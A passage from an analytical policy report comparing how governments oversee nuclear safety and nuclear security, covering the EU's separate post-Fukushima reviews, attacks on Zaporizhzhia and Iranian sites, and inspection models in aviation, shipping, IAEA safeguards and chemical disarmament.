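These rules were already weak in the 1980s, when Iraq bombed the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. According to BASIC's *Echoes of the Past*, Iran complained that the IAEA had failed to respond. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, replied by citing Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and a 1983 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference against armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations. Article 56 restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but does not mention enrichment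 plants or research reactors, and Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol. The General Conference's resolution is not binding.

Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, since 4 March 2022. Its six reactors are shut down, but the pumps that cool the fuel still need electricity. An attack on 23 September 2025 cut the last power line and left the plant without outside power for four weeks, until the two armies agreed to a local ceasefire for repairs (Arms Control Association, *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia*, 2025). In December the plant lost all outside power for the twelfth time in the war, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*.

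The IAEA has kept staff at the plant since September 2022, and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has proposed five principles for protecting it. The first is that nobody should attack the plant or fire from it. Governments have not made the principles binding. In September 2025 the General Conference adopted a resolution on Ukraine's nuclear sites by 62 votes to 7, with 46 abstentions, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025). In 2026 the Board of Governors called attacks on the plant's power supply a direct threat to nuclear safety. The United States, alongside Russia, voted against such a text for the first time, according to Babel's *The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution*.

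In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment complexes at Fordow and Natanz. In September 2025 Iran, China, Russia and others proposed a General Conference resolution against such attacks. Iran withdrew it before a vote and blamed American pressure, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities*. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again from late February 2026 and hit what remained of its nuclear infrastructure, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reports.

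The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no more success at their 2026 review conference. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that a late draft dropped Grossi's five principles and kept only general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The parties still failed to reach consensus, largely because of Iran.

In September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). According to Russia's mission in Vienna, the General Conference failed later that month to agree on any of its five usual resolutions, including those on safety and security (RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026).

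By September 2026, four and a half years of danger at Zaporizhzhia and two bombing campaigns in Iran had produced no new binding rule. This is only limited evidence that governments will not act on even a visible threat to a nuclear plant with identifiable neighbours. The states whose conduct a new rule would restrict include Russia and the United States, which can veto any Security Council resolution and help to block consensus elsewhere. Thieves and terrorists have no such power to block rules against them. Neither war has yet caused a release of radiation on anything like the scale of Chernobyl, so the comparison with 1986 also remains incomplete.

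### Would a "security Chernobyl" have closed the gap?

Some good evidence supports the idea that nuclear security stayed weaker only because it has had no disaster like Chernobyl. Governments shelved an emergency treaty after an earlier accident whose effects stayed inside one country, then adopted two such treaties within months of Chernobyl, whose effects crossed borders. In the 1990s, they agreed to regular questioning about dangerous reactors, but not about poorly guarded nuclear material from the same region.

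Accidents, thefts and attacks explain only part of why the security regime stayed weaker. Chernobyl quickly led to a duty to warn and help, but it took the Soviet collapse as well to bring about the duty to report on safety. Fukushima produced no new treaty duty. Most importantly, the 2001 attacks made nuclear security urgent, yet governments still kept reports and peer review out of the 2005 Amendment.

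A defender of the idea could fairly reply that the deaths on 11 September were not caused by a foreign government's failure to guard its plutonium. An attack with stolen nuclear material, traced to a particular storeroom, would give the victims' government a much stronger reason to demand answers from the owner and from everyone else who stores such material. No such attack has happened, so this remains untested.

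There are also too few cases to show which explanation is right. Almost everything distinctive about safety comes from one accident, and the events differ in their decade, the cost of the proposed remedy, the number of governments that had to agree and whether a draft already existed. With perhaps eight events and at least as many differences between them, one can find patterns that fit several explanations.

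A security disaster might not push governments in the same direction as an accident. After Chernobyl the public wanted to know more about reactors, but in October 2001 the American nuclear regulator took its entire website offline to look for anything that might help an attacker. A successful attack on a nuclear site might well lead governments to spend more on guards and adopt stricter rules, but make them even less willing to show each other how those guards perform.

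## The European Union's separate safety and security reviews after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the European Union (EU) reviewed the safety and the security of its nuclear power plants separately in 2011 and 2012. The two reviews are close to a controlled comparison because they covered the same governments and reactors, followed the same accident, and ran on nearly the same timetable. The safety review ended with public findings on 17 countries, while the security review ended with a list of good practices and no findings on any country.

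### How terrorism left the stress tests

On 21 March 2011, ten days after the tsunami, EU energy ministers agreed on the idea of a "stress test" for nuclear plants, according to the Council of the European Union (2011). The European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, ordered the tests later that week. It wanted independent national authorities to assess every plant, experts from other countries to review their work, and the results to be public. According to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), the leaders left the details to the Commission, the EU's executive, and to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the national safety regulators.

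Günther Oettinger, the EU's energy commissioner, wanted the stress tests to cover terrorist attacks. Austria, which has no nuclear power plants, and Germany supported him. France and the United Kingdom objected, arguing that tests with national security implications should stay in national hands, according to AFP's *EU to test nuclear plants' safety after bargaining* (2011). World Nuclear News' *European stress tests still to be finalised* reported that a meeting on 12 May ended without agreement. The next day, according to Agence Europe, negotiators had a compromise that separated natural disasters and accidents from terrorism, cyber-attacks and air crashes. The regulators and the Commission settled the final terms on 24 May and left terrorism to a new working group.

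The final terms left some overlap between the two reviews. The safety regulators would examine what happens when a plant loses its power or cooling, whatever the cause, while the working group would deal with preventing attacks. The Commission's guide, which appears in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2011), pointed out that engineers calculate the damage from an aircraft crash from the plane's weight and speed and the thickness of the walls, so the calculation is the same whether or not the crash is deliberate. The Commission therefore presented the tests as covering the effects of terrorist attacks. But World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* noted that each national regulator would decide whether to include aircraft crashes. By October 2012 the Commission answered "No" to the question of whether the checks had included resistance to terrorist attacks, in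 a text reproduced in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012).

### The safety review

The safety tests began on 1 June 2011. Participation was voluntary, but all 14 EU members with working nuclear power plants took part. So did Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant, and two EU neighbours, Switzerland and Ukraine. The tests covered 165 reactors: 132 operating and 13 closed in the EU, 15 in Ukraine and five in Switzerland.

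First, plant operators assessed their plants against a common specification and reported by 31 October. The assessments covered earthquakes, floods, extreme weather, the loss of electricity or cooling, and the management of a severe accident. Operators had to assume that protective measures failed one after another and work out how long staff would have before the fuel was damaged. National regulators then checked the assessments, added requirements where they saw fit, and submitted national reports by 31 December.

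Foreign experts reviewed those reports between January and April 2012. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) describes how more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries sent the regulators over 2,000 written questions. In February the reviewers met for two weeks in Luxembourg, where each of the 17 countries had to present its report to three teams and answer their questions. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant they had chosen. Nobody could review their own country. The regulator under review could comment on the draft findings, but the visiting team had the final say.

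This process was much more demanding than the questioning under the Safety Convention, and more of it was public. ENSREG published every national report in English, along with the reviewers' findings on each country. It also recommended that companies publish their own reports unless doing so would harm other interests, such as security, and many companies published theirs. Reviewers who needed protected information could see it once they had security clearance.

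The reviewers and the Commission found weaknesses at many reactors. Of the 145 EU reactors, 81 lacked emergency equipment stored where it would survive general devastation, 32 had no filtered vents for relieving pressure inside the containment building, and 24 had no backup emergency control room. At four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor. National regulators nevertheless concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons, and the Commission had no power to overrule them.

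The countries then wrote action plans, which they agreed to submit to another peer review in 2013. Most have continued to report on their progress about every two years, and ENSREG lists a status report from 2023.

### The security review

The EU's member governments set up the Ad Hoc Group on Nuclear Security on 21 July 2011. Poland and then Denmark chaired the group, which consisted of security experts from the member states. Its mandate covered theft, sabotage and unauthorised access at nuclear power plants, but according to the Council of the European Union's *Report of the Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security* (2012), the experts were to study methods of protection. They did not examine any particular plant or discuss any member state's special characteristics.

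In September the Polish chair sent governments a classified questionnaire, and almost all of them replied. The group drew up a list of 32 practices that most of the replies had in common. It left out anything that depended on national circumstances, and stressed that the list did not "in any way reflect an assessment" of how countries protected their plants. In 2012 it turned to computer security, the IAEA's advisory missions, deliberate aircraft crashes, emergency planning, and exercises. Ten countries gave 14 presentations on their experience.

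Some of the advice was fairly specific. The group recommended that a plant's own guards hold an exercise every three months and another with the local police every year, and that a national exercise involving special forces take place every 18 to 24 months. But the report does not identify which countries did any of this. The group's only statement about actual performance was that all member states had security arrangements based on the amended Physical Protection Convention and IAEA recommendations, and that these were "commensurate to the extent of the nuclear industry" in each country.

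The experts did want foreign reviewers to look at individual plants. They recommended that every member state with nuclear power plants regularly invite an IAEA physical protection mission, for example every ten years, with a follow-up visit about three years later. The host would receive a confidential report and decide what to tell the public. The group saw confidentiality as an advantage because reviewers could be "openly critical" without worrying about how the public would interpret their words.

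| | Safety review | Security review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | National safety regulators, then foreign experts | Member states' security experts |
| Subject | 165 reactors in 17 countries | Methods of protecting nuclear power plants |
| Visits | Every participating country | None |
| Results by country | 17 published reviews | None |
| Final product | Recommendations and national action plans | 32 good practices and general recommendations |

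The two groups were supposed to tell each other about relevant recommendations. Their representatives exchanged a few presentations, but the security experts judged the value of coordination "limited" because the safety group was examining plants and the security group was examining methods. The safety results also came out on 25 April 2012, only a month before the security group agreed on its final report.

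### Official reasons and outside criticism

In May 2011 the Commission gave two reasons for treating the prevention of attacks separately from the stress tests. Counter-terrorism was a matter of national security, and so of sovereignty. Measures against terrorists also "cannot be made public", whereas the stress tests would be.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)784* (November 2011) added a practical reason for reviewing security separately. Few national safety regulators were responsible for security, which member states divided among different bodies. But the Commission conceded in the same document that no safety assessment could be complete without a similar analysis of security.

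Officials still defended the separation after both reviews had finished. In September 2012, 45 people, including safety regulators from 18 EU countries, attended a Commission seminar on aircraft crashes. The participants wanted to keep safety and security clearly apart "because of the different level of institutional responsibility and transparency" towards the public.

France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN (2011), defended the split on legal grounds. It said preventing security risks was outside the remit of both the safety regulators and the Commission, and that the European Council had not asked for it in March. This argument has some merit, because safety inspectors would have needed other agencies' cooperation to judge a police response. But the national leaders who ordered the tests could have told those agencies to take part in a joint review.

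The sharpest criticism of the result came from a trade magazine, Nuclear Engineering International (2012), which complained that the security report "speaks in abstract generalities" and that the group had removed all context from its good practices. The magazine asked which governments had failed to answer the questionnaire fully, and how the group could call security "commensurate" with the size of each country's industry without a common measure. It requested only "credible generalisations", not the evidence itself.

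The Greens in the European Parliament had expected little from the start. In Greens/EFA's *Nuclear stress tests*, co-president Rebecca Harms said the proposed working group smacked of a "face-saving exercise". In December 2011 Greenpeace activists entered the French plant at Nogent-sur-Seine to expose its weak security. The French MEP Corinne Lepage then urged Oettinger to extend the stress tests to terrorism, Agence Europe reported, but the reviews stayed separate.

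World Nuclear News' *EU nuclear security on track* was more favourable, emphasising how many good practices the group had identified and its call for further cooperation. Even the critic at Nuclear Engineering International conceded that the report might be adequate for now, since Fukushima had not been a security breach and the public did not need reassurance about one.

### Same reactors, different treatment

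The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that security got weaker treatment because sabotage threatens neighbouring countries less. Both reviews covered the same power plants, so the same neighbours were at risk. The security experts accepted this, and in a press release on their report, the Council of the European Union called the cross-border nature of any nuclear incident a "strong motivation for close cooperation".

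Austria asked about sabotage as well as accidents. But France and Britain, which together had 77 of the EU's 145 reactors, accepted foreign questions about safety and refused those about security.

It is harder to tell why they refused, because concern for either sovereignty or secrecy could explain it. France and Britain were also the only EU members with nuclear weapons, so they had more secrets to protect and perhaps more reason to regard security as their own affair.

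The need to keep secrets from the public can't fully explain why the security group examined no country's arrangements. The group already worked with classified documents, and its interim report was not public, so it could have examined each country in private and published a short summary. Governments may still have been unwilling to trust 26 others with the details, and their support for small, confidential IAEA missions fits that worry. But that support could equally reflect a concern for sovereignty, since the host government invites the mission and controls the report.

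The safety review also disclosed facts that could interest a saboteur, such as how many reactors had no backup control room or had less than an hour's margin after losing power. The Commission published further information on each plant. Governments evidently did not withhold everything that might help an attacker, perhaps because they judged that disclosure had a greater public benefit for safety than for security, or simply that these facts belonged to regulators who were used to publishing.

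That habit suggests that the division of responsibilities is a partial explanation. The safety regulators had a working network, and their Western European association, WENRA, drafted the technical specification in less than a month. The security regulators' association, founded in 2004 on WENRA's model, had 13 member countries and existed partly to exchange information confidentially. Its chair attended only the last four meetings of the Ad Hoc Group, as an observer. But governments had created both networks, so the security network's weakness may be as much a result of their earlier reluctance as a reason for their choice in 2011.

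The comparison's biggest flaw is that Fukushima was a safety event. It gave the safety reviewers specific questions to ask about floods, power cuts and melting fuel, and it made the public in every nuclear country want answers. The security group had no comparable failure to study. The EU case therefore can't show how much the reviews differed because of their subjects and how much because of the kind of disaster that prompted them. A fairer test would also include a case in which the same governments reviewed both safety and security after a terrorist attack on a nuclear plant.

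### Safety and security in Euratom law

The EU's law was already uneven before Fukushima. In 2009, Euratom had adopted a binding Nuclear Safety Directive that turned the requirements of the Safety Convention into European law. Member states had until July 2011 to write it into national law. Twelve missed the deadline, and the Commission began legal proceedings against them. Each state remained responsible for enforcing safety at its own plants.

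Partly because of the stress tests, governments amended the directive in 2014 to make regulators more independent, improve public access to information, and add peer reviews on particular safety topics. The amendment made binding a form of the foreign scrutiny that countries had accepted voluntarily in 2011. Governments had failed to make a comparable change to the global Safety Convention.

Euratom also has its own inspectors, who check the accounts for civil nuclear material in every member state, including those with nuclear weapons, and carry out independent on-site inspections, according to the European Commission's *EU efforts to strengthen nuclear security* (2016). So France and Britain had accepted European inspectors at their civil nuclear sites long before they refused a joint security review. But the inspectors' job was to verify the material, not to assess how well it was guarded.

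Euratom joined the amended Physical Protection Convention in December 2015, after all the member states had ratified it. In its 2016 summary of the EU's work on nuclear security, the Commission listed the safety directive and binding rules on radioactive sources, but no directive on protecting nuclear plants against theft and sabotage. Some binding security duties were planned as part of more general laws. In 2012, for example, the Commission planned a law that would require electricity companies, including those with nuclear plants, to secure their computer systems and report serious breaches to the authorities.

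The regulators have since worked on the boundary between safety and security. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) records that its members created a task force of safety and security experts in 2017 to identify where their work conflicted and where they could cooperate. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ENSREG set up a group on nuclear safety during armed conflict. ENSREG had declined to consider terrorism in 2011 because security was outside its mandate, but it could treat deliberate attacks by armies as a safety issue.

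## Security rules that became binding in aviation, shipping, safeguards and chemical disarmament

France and Britain refused a joint review of nuclear security in 2011, although both had accepted outside inspection of security at their seaports for years. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) provided for inspections, supervised by the European Commission, to assess how well each member state checked its own ports and ships. The two governments' refusal therefore cannot have rested on a belief that foreigners should never judge their physical security.

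Strong international oversight exists in civil aviation, shipping, IAEA safeguards and the treaty banning chemical weapons, even though governments have police powers or secrets at stake in these fields. This suggests that neither sovereignty nor secrecy rules it out. Aviation and shipping rules resemble nuclear security rules because they protect against criminals and terrorists. Safeguards and the chemical weapons treaty concern governments' own conduct, but their inspectors enter places at least as sensitive as an airport.

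### Aviation: binding standards and confidential audits

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states. The convention's technical rules are in its annexes. ICAO's 36-state governing Council adopted Annex 17, which covers security, in March 1974 after several years of frequent hijackings.

ICAO's *Annex 17* (2022) contains standards, to which governments "will conform", and recommended practices, which they need only try to follow. A government that can't meet a standard may depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference. The standards require each state to have a written national security programme, name an authority to run it, keep the threat under constant review and protect sensitive information. ICAO puts the detailed procedures in a separate manual with restricted circulation.

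The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can change an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect without ratification unless a majority of all member states object. On 7 December 2001, less than three months after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted new provisions on cockpit protection, threat information and domestic flights, which applied from July 2002. By 2022 it had amended Annex 17, which covers aviation security, eighteen times. The 2005 Amendment on nuclear security, by contrast, took eleven years to gather enough ratifications to enter into force.

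Some of the rules still leave states discretion. For domestic flights, states must apply their security measures only "to the extent practicable", based on their own risk assessment.

ICAO has audited states' aviation security since 2002. According to *The Audit Process*, ICAO gives a government four to six months' notice and asks it to sign a memorandum of understanding if it hasn't already. The government then fills in a questionnaire and compliance checklists and sends relevant documents. ICAO (2025) publicly posts the auditors' standard questions on its website. In an on-site audit, the team visits one or more airports, gathers evidence and gives the government its preliminary findings before leaving. ICAO sends a confidential report within 60 days, and the government has another 60 days to submit a plan for correcting the faults.

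An ICAO audit can extend well beyond the aviation regulator. In November 2025, auditors spent two weeks in Thailand and visited the immigration bureau, the customs department, Bangkok's Suvarnabhumi Airport, Chiang Mai Airport and an air traffic control centre, according to The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025).

ICAO releases the full report only to the audited state. Other member states see two charts on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. One shows how well the audited state oversees aviation security, and the other shows how far it complies with Annex 17.

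ICAO has a faster procedure for urgent problems, such as when auditors find that an airport lets unscreened bags onto aircraft and the national authority allows flights to continue. If an ICAO committee confirms the finding, the government receives written notice within 15 days of the post-audit debriefing and has at most 15 more days to act. If it doesn't fix the problem, ICAO tells all member states that the country has an unresolved "significant security concern", but not what it is. ICAO (2025) reported to its Assembly that governments dealt with 17 such problems from 2022 to 2024 before ICAO announced them. Such a warning can apparently embarrass a government into acting without revealing anything useful to a terrorist, though some of these governments might have acted anyway.

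The organisation carried out 84 security audits in those three years, 13 of them from documents alone. It audited China, India, Pakistan and the United States, among others. The last three accepted these aviation audits even though, as of 2012, they had hosted no foreign or IAEA review of their nuclear security.

Aviation is also more secretive about security than about safety. In the same report, ICAO named the six countries with unresolved safety concerns, including Russia. It counted 24 unresolved security concerns in 11 countries but did not name the countries. Governments still have to undergo security audits, even though secrecy restricts who can learn the results.

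Despite the audits, average compliance with Annex 17 was about 71% at the end of 2024, and states did worst at checking the quality of their own security measures. Only 87 of the 188 audited states scored above 75% for their oversight systems. Governments asked to postpone roughly 30% of the security audits, often so late that ICAO couldn't arrange another in time. Because results are confidential, governments can also publicise good ones and keep quiet about poor ones. Oman's regulator announced its result under the headline *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025). Still, ICAO audits nearly every state, so it can calculate average compliance, which nobody can do for the guarding of plutonium.

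### Shipping: checks on whatever enters the port

Aviation rules changed quickly after the September 2001 attacks, unsurprisingly, because the attackers used aircraft. Shipping is a fairer comparison with nuclear security, since the attackers hit neither ports nor nuclear plants. On 12 December 2002, fifteen months after the attacks, a conference of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted binding rules for ships and ports, which applied from 1 July 2004. Shipping had also been attacked recently, however, when bombers struck a French oil tanker off Yemen two months before the conference.

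Governments saved time by adding the rules to an existing treaty, the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Changes to its technical provisions can take effect without ratification unless enough parties object. Using a treaty on ships to regulate ports was unusual, but the preamble to the *International Code for the Security of Ships and of Port Facilities* (ISPS Code) describes it as "the speediest means" of bringing the measures into force. Part A of the Code is mandatory and Part B is guidance.

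Under the Code, a ship must have a security plan based on an assessment of its weaknesses. The country where the ship is registered, or an organisation acting for it, checks the arrangements and issues a security certificate. When the ship approaches a foreign port, officials may ask for proof of the certificate and for the security measures taken at its last ten ports of call, but they may not demand the details of the security plan. If the master refuses to answer, the port may deny the ship entry.

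Once the ship is in port, officials must accept a valid certificate unless they have "clear grounds" to believe that the ship breaks the rules. If they do, they can inspect, delay or detain it, or restrict its movements. They may expel a ship or deny it entry only if it poses an immediate threat that they can't remove another way. A shipowner can claim compensation for undue delay. The government must report serious measures in writing to the country of registration and notify the IMO, which makes it harder to use security as an excuse for harassing a rival's ships.

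Under IMO guidance, governments should not treat ships from countries outside the convention more favourably than ships from countries that joined. Shipowners therefore don't benefit when their country stays out, because their ships will face the same questions in foreign ports.

Oversight of ports is much weaker. Each government approves security plans for its own ports, tells the IMO which ports have approved plans, and sends an updated list every five years. The treaty gives the IMO no power to inspect the ports. A foreign official can learn that a port has an approved plan but not whether the port follows it, much as under the Physical Protection Convention.

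In both shipping and nuclear security, therefore, the international rules are strictest for things that travel between countries and looser for places within a single country.

Ports do face indirect pressure, because ships sail from them to other countries. The US Coast Guard visits foreign ports and imposes conditions on ships arriving from those it considers badly protected. These conditions delay ships and cost shipping companies money, and the companies can switch to other ports. The European Union went further among its own members, extending the rules to some domestic shipping and adding the inspections that France and Britain had accepted long before the stress tests.

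### Safeguards: access to plants with valuable secrets

The IAEA's safeguards inspectors, who check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already visit many of the sites that nuclear security is meant to protect. In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

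Under the usual agreement, inspectors check a government's accounts by measuring a sample of its nuclear material, as the lecture notes *International Safeguards* explain. On routine visits they may enter only agreed "strategic points" in a plant, where they can measure or watch the material. The government can object to a particular inspector, but repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board. It can also ask the agency to study especially sensitive plant designs on the government's premises, so that no copy leaves the country.

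Uranium enrichment plants show why governments wanted these limits. The design of their centrifuges is valuable to competitors and would help anyone trying to build a bomb. But inspectors need to know that the operator hasn't rearranged the pipes to make weapon-grade uranium. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge hall at short notice and walk along an agreed route, where they could see changes to the pipework without studying the machines.

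Governments have since accepted wider access. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which states declare all their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. By mid-2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force. Article 7 of the protocol lets a state ask for special arrangements to protect commercial secrets, information that would help others make weapons, or the site's physical protection, but these arrangements must not stop the agency from doing the work needed to confirm that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity.

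Governments have therefore already agreed how to let foreign inspectors into a guarded nuclear building without showing them how the guards work. Secrecy about physical protection would be harder to reconcile with a visit meant solely to judge the guards.

Inspectors also work under strict confidentiality rules. Article 5 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA bars the agency from publishing what it learns or giving it to other states. The agency may share only what is necessary with its Board and with staff who need it for their work. Older safeguards rules, the model for agreements with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbid IAEA staff to disclose industrial secrets except to the Director General and colleagues he authorises.

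Other governments therefore receive mainly the agency's conclusions. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA had reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning it believed all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A neighbouring state can rely on that judgement without seeing a plant's accounts or drawings. A security regime could in principle work the same way, with a small team reporting only whether a country met an agreed standard.

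However, the fear that inspections will help foreign spies is reasonable. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US agents had worked under cover on United Nations teams searching for Iraq's banned weapons. A government that remembers this may doubt any promise of confidentiality, and it would probably worry more about revealing where its guards are posted than how much uranium it has.

A binding duty to admit inspectors also can't force a determined government to let them in. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025, and that the Bushehr power station was the only place in the country where it could still carry out inspections. According to the IAEA, 15 states with little nuclear material also still had outdated agreements in 2024 that left the agency unable to draw any conclusion about them.

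### Chemical weapons: managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and gives inspectors unusually wide rights to look for them. Its parties set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to carry out the inspections. Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants. Any party that suspects a violation can also request a "challenge inspection" of almost any place in another member country, including a military base.

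The suspected government may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land in the country. It can't veto the visit, but the organisation's Executive Council can stop it within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote of its members. The government must let the team onto the site within 108 hours of its arrival. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor the exits to check whether anyone is removing evidence.

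Managed access lets an inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, one country might suspect nerve agent production in a hangar where another is building a secret aircraft. Before the inspectors enter, staff may put away papers, log off the computers and cover the aircraft with a sheet. They can limit the chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. If the site has many rooms, the government can ask the team to choose a certain number at random, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a room.

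The government must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the alleged violation, perhaps by lifting part of the sheet or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors record what they could and couldn't see. Refusing to show anything would count against the government when the Executive Council considers their report.

This is good evidence that secrecy can affect how an inspection is done without preventing it. Governments agreed in principle to inspections even at military sites, which both nuclear treaties exclude. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the procedure for the most sensitive cases remained untested. The United States also weakened its commitment in 1998 with a law that lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds and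 forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

### How nuclear security compares

| Field | Secrets at stake | What outsiders can examine | Who shares the risk | Pressure on a state that fails | Legal body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Gaps in screening and access control | National authorities and airports | Countries linked by air routes | Extra checks; loss of flights | ICAO, which can change rules without ratification |
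| Shipping | Ship and port security plans | Foreign ships; very little at ports | Countries linked by sea routes | Delay, detention or refusal of ships | IMO and an existing treaty |
| Safeguards | Plant designs and processes | Declared plants, and more under a protocol | States that fear a new nuclear power | Referral to the Security Council; loss of nuclear trade | IAEA |
| Chemical weapons | Unrelated industrial and military secrets | Chemical plants, and almost any site on challenge | Possible targets of chemical weapons | Loss of treaty rights; limits on chemical trade | New organisation |
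| Nuclear security | Guards, sensors and response times | Whatever the state chooses to show | Neighbours for sabotage, unknown cities for theft | Mainly conditions set by suppliers | IAEA, without power to oversee security |

All five fields involve secrets, so secrecy alone can't explain why nuclear security differs from the others. Secrecy has mostly affected who carries out the checks and who reads the results. Where secrets matter, governments have preferred confidential reports from a few professional inspectors to an open debate among all the parties. It may therefore have been wrong to expect a treaty meeting modelled on the Safety Convention for nuclear security. But the experts of 2001 ruled out compulsory oversight of any kind, and secrecy doesn't explain why governments also declined a confidential audit.

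Sovereignty helps to enforce security rules in shipping, because a government has the right to decide which ships may enter its ports. The same is largely true of aircraft. A country can set conditions for arrivals without relying on an international body to enforce them, and other governments accept those conditions because they want access. In nuclear security, sovereignty only protects a country from inspection by others.

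The difference comes from cross-border traffic, because a country exposed to another's poor airport security can stop the flights between them. In 1993 the United States suspended air services with Lagos for this reason, and it kept the ban in place for about six years. Airlines, passengers and traders all lose money from such a ban, so the government at fault soon hears complaints at home. A poorly secured reactor creates no similar traffic for neighbouring countries to block, and the people who might suffer from a theft of its plutonium usually have no dealings with the plant.

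Trade in nuclear fuel and technology is the closest equivalent. A supplier can refuse to sell until the buyer promises to follow INFCIRC/225. But this works best on countries that need imports, and gives suppliers little leverage over states with their own fuel industries, which tend to have the largest stocks of nuclear material.

International traffic also makes it obvious that one country's security failures can endanger others. Aviation News Online's *IATA urged stakeholders to focus on global standards* quotes Alexandre de Juniac, then head of the airlines' trade association IATA, as saying of airports, "A weakness anywhere in the system affects everyone." The same is true of plutonium stores, but the exposure is easier to see in aviation, where officials can tell from a flight schedule which countries' flights will arrive that day.

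The lack of a sanction can't fully explain the gap between nuclear safety and security, because the Safety Convention has no sanction either. No country can turn away its neighbour's reactor, yet governments still report on reactor safety every three years. The missing sanction helps to explain why nuclear security has no enforcement like that in shipping, but it poorly explains the lack of similar reports on security, which would require only that governments be willing to answer questions.

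An existing legal body seems to help but isn't essential. ICAO and the IMO could act within months because they had treaties that governments could amend without ratifying each change. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had no such body and created one, but only after many years of negotiation. Nuclear security already had the IAEA, but the agency had no way to make new security rules binding without every state's consent.

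### Limits of the comparison

Governments accepted safeguards as part of a wider bargain. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted in the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. In return, those states gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament negotiations and some assurance that their rivals were not building bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers gave up very little secrecy because the treaty didn't require them to accept inspections. An agreement on nuclear security would have placed the heaviest demands on the countries with the most nuclear material, without offering them a comparable reward.

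The chemical weapons treaty partly answers this objection because its duties apply equally to countries with and without nuclear weapons. But it was also a bargain in which each government accepted inspectors in order to check whether others had given up their chemical weapons. Chemical companies had a commercial reason to support membership, since the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. A government that opens its plutonium store to reviewers can only hope that others will guard theirs better in return.

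Managed access suits some inspections better than others. Inspectors looking for nerve agent don't need to see an aircraft that the host has covered. In a nuclear security review, the secrets are often what the reviewers have come to examine. If staff cover the alarm panel and hide the guards' timetable, the reviewers will learn little about whether the site could stop an attack. Aviation is therefore a better model than chemical disarmament, because its auditors can examine the weaknesses themselves and confidentiality rules protect what they find.

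But a government could sensibly accept a security audit at its main airport and still refuse one at its plutonium store. Millions of people pass through airport security every day, and anyone with a ticket can study it. A thief starts out knowing far less about a plutonium store, so a leaked audit report would help him more. The damage could also be far greater, because a single theft might provide enough material for a bomb.

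That argument is strongest for locks, sensors and response times. Much of an ICAO audit covers less sensitive matters, such as whether the national authority has legal powers, trains its staff, inspects airports and makes operators correct faults. Foreign auditors could ask a nuclear regulator similar questions without visiting a nuclear site. But they might then approve a country with excellent paperwork and poor physical protection, so at least some of them would have to visit sites.

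## How treaty review works in practice for safety and for security

Parties to the Safety Convention judge one another largely from written reports. The review includes no plant visits, and governments that question others must also answer questions themselves. The parties last met for a review in Vienna in April 2026. The parties to the amended Physical Protection Convention have held only one conference, in 2022, and will hold the next in April 2027.

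### Lithuania's safety report

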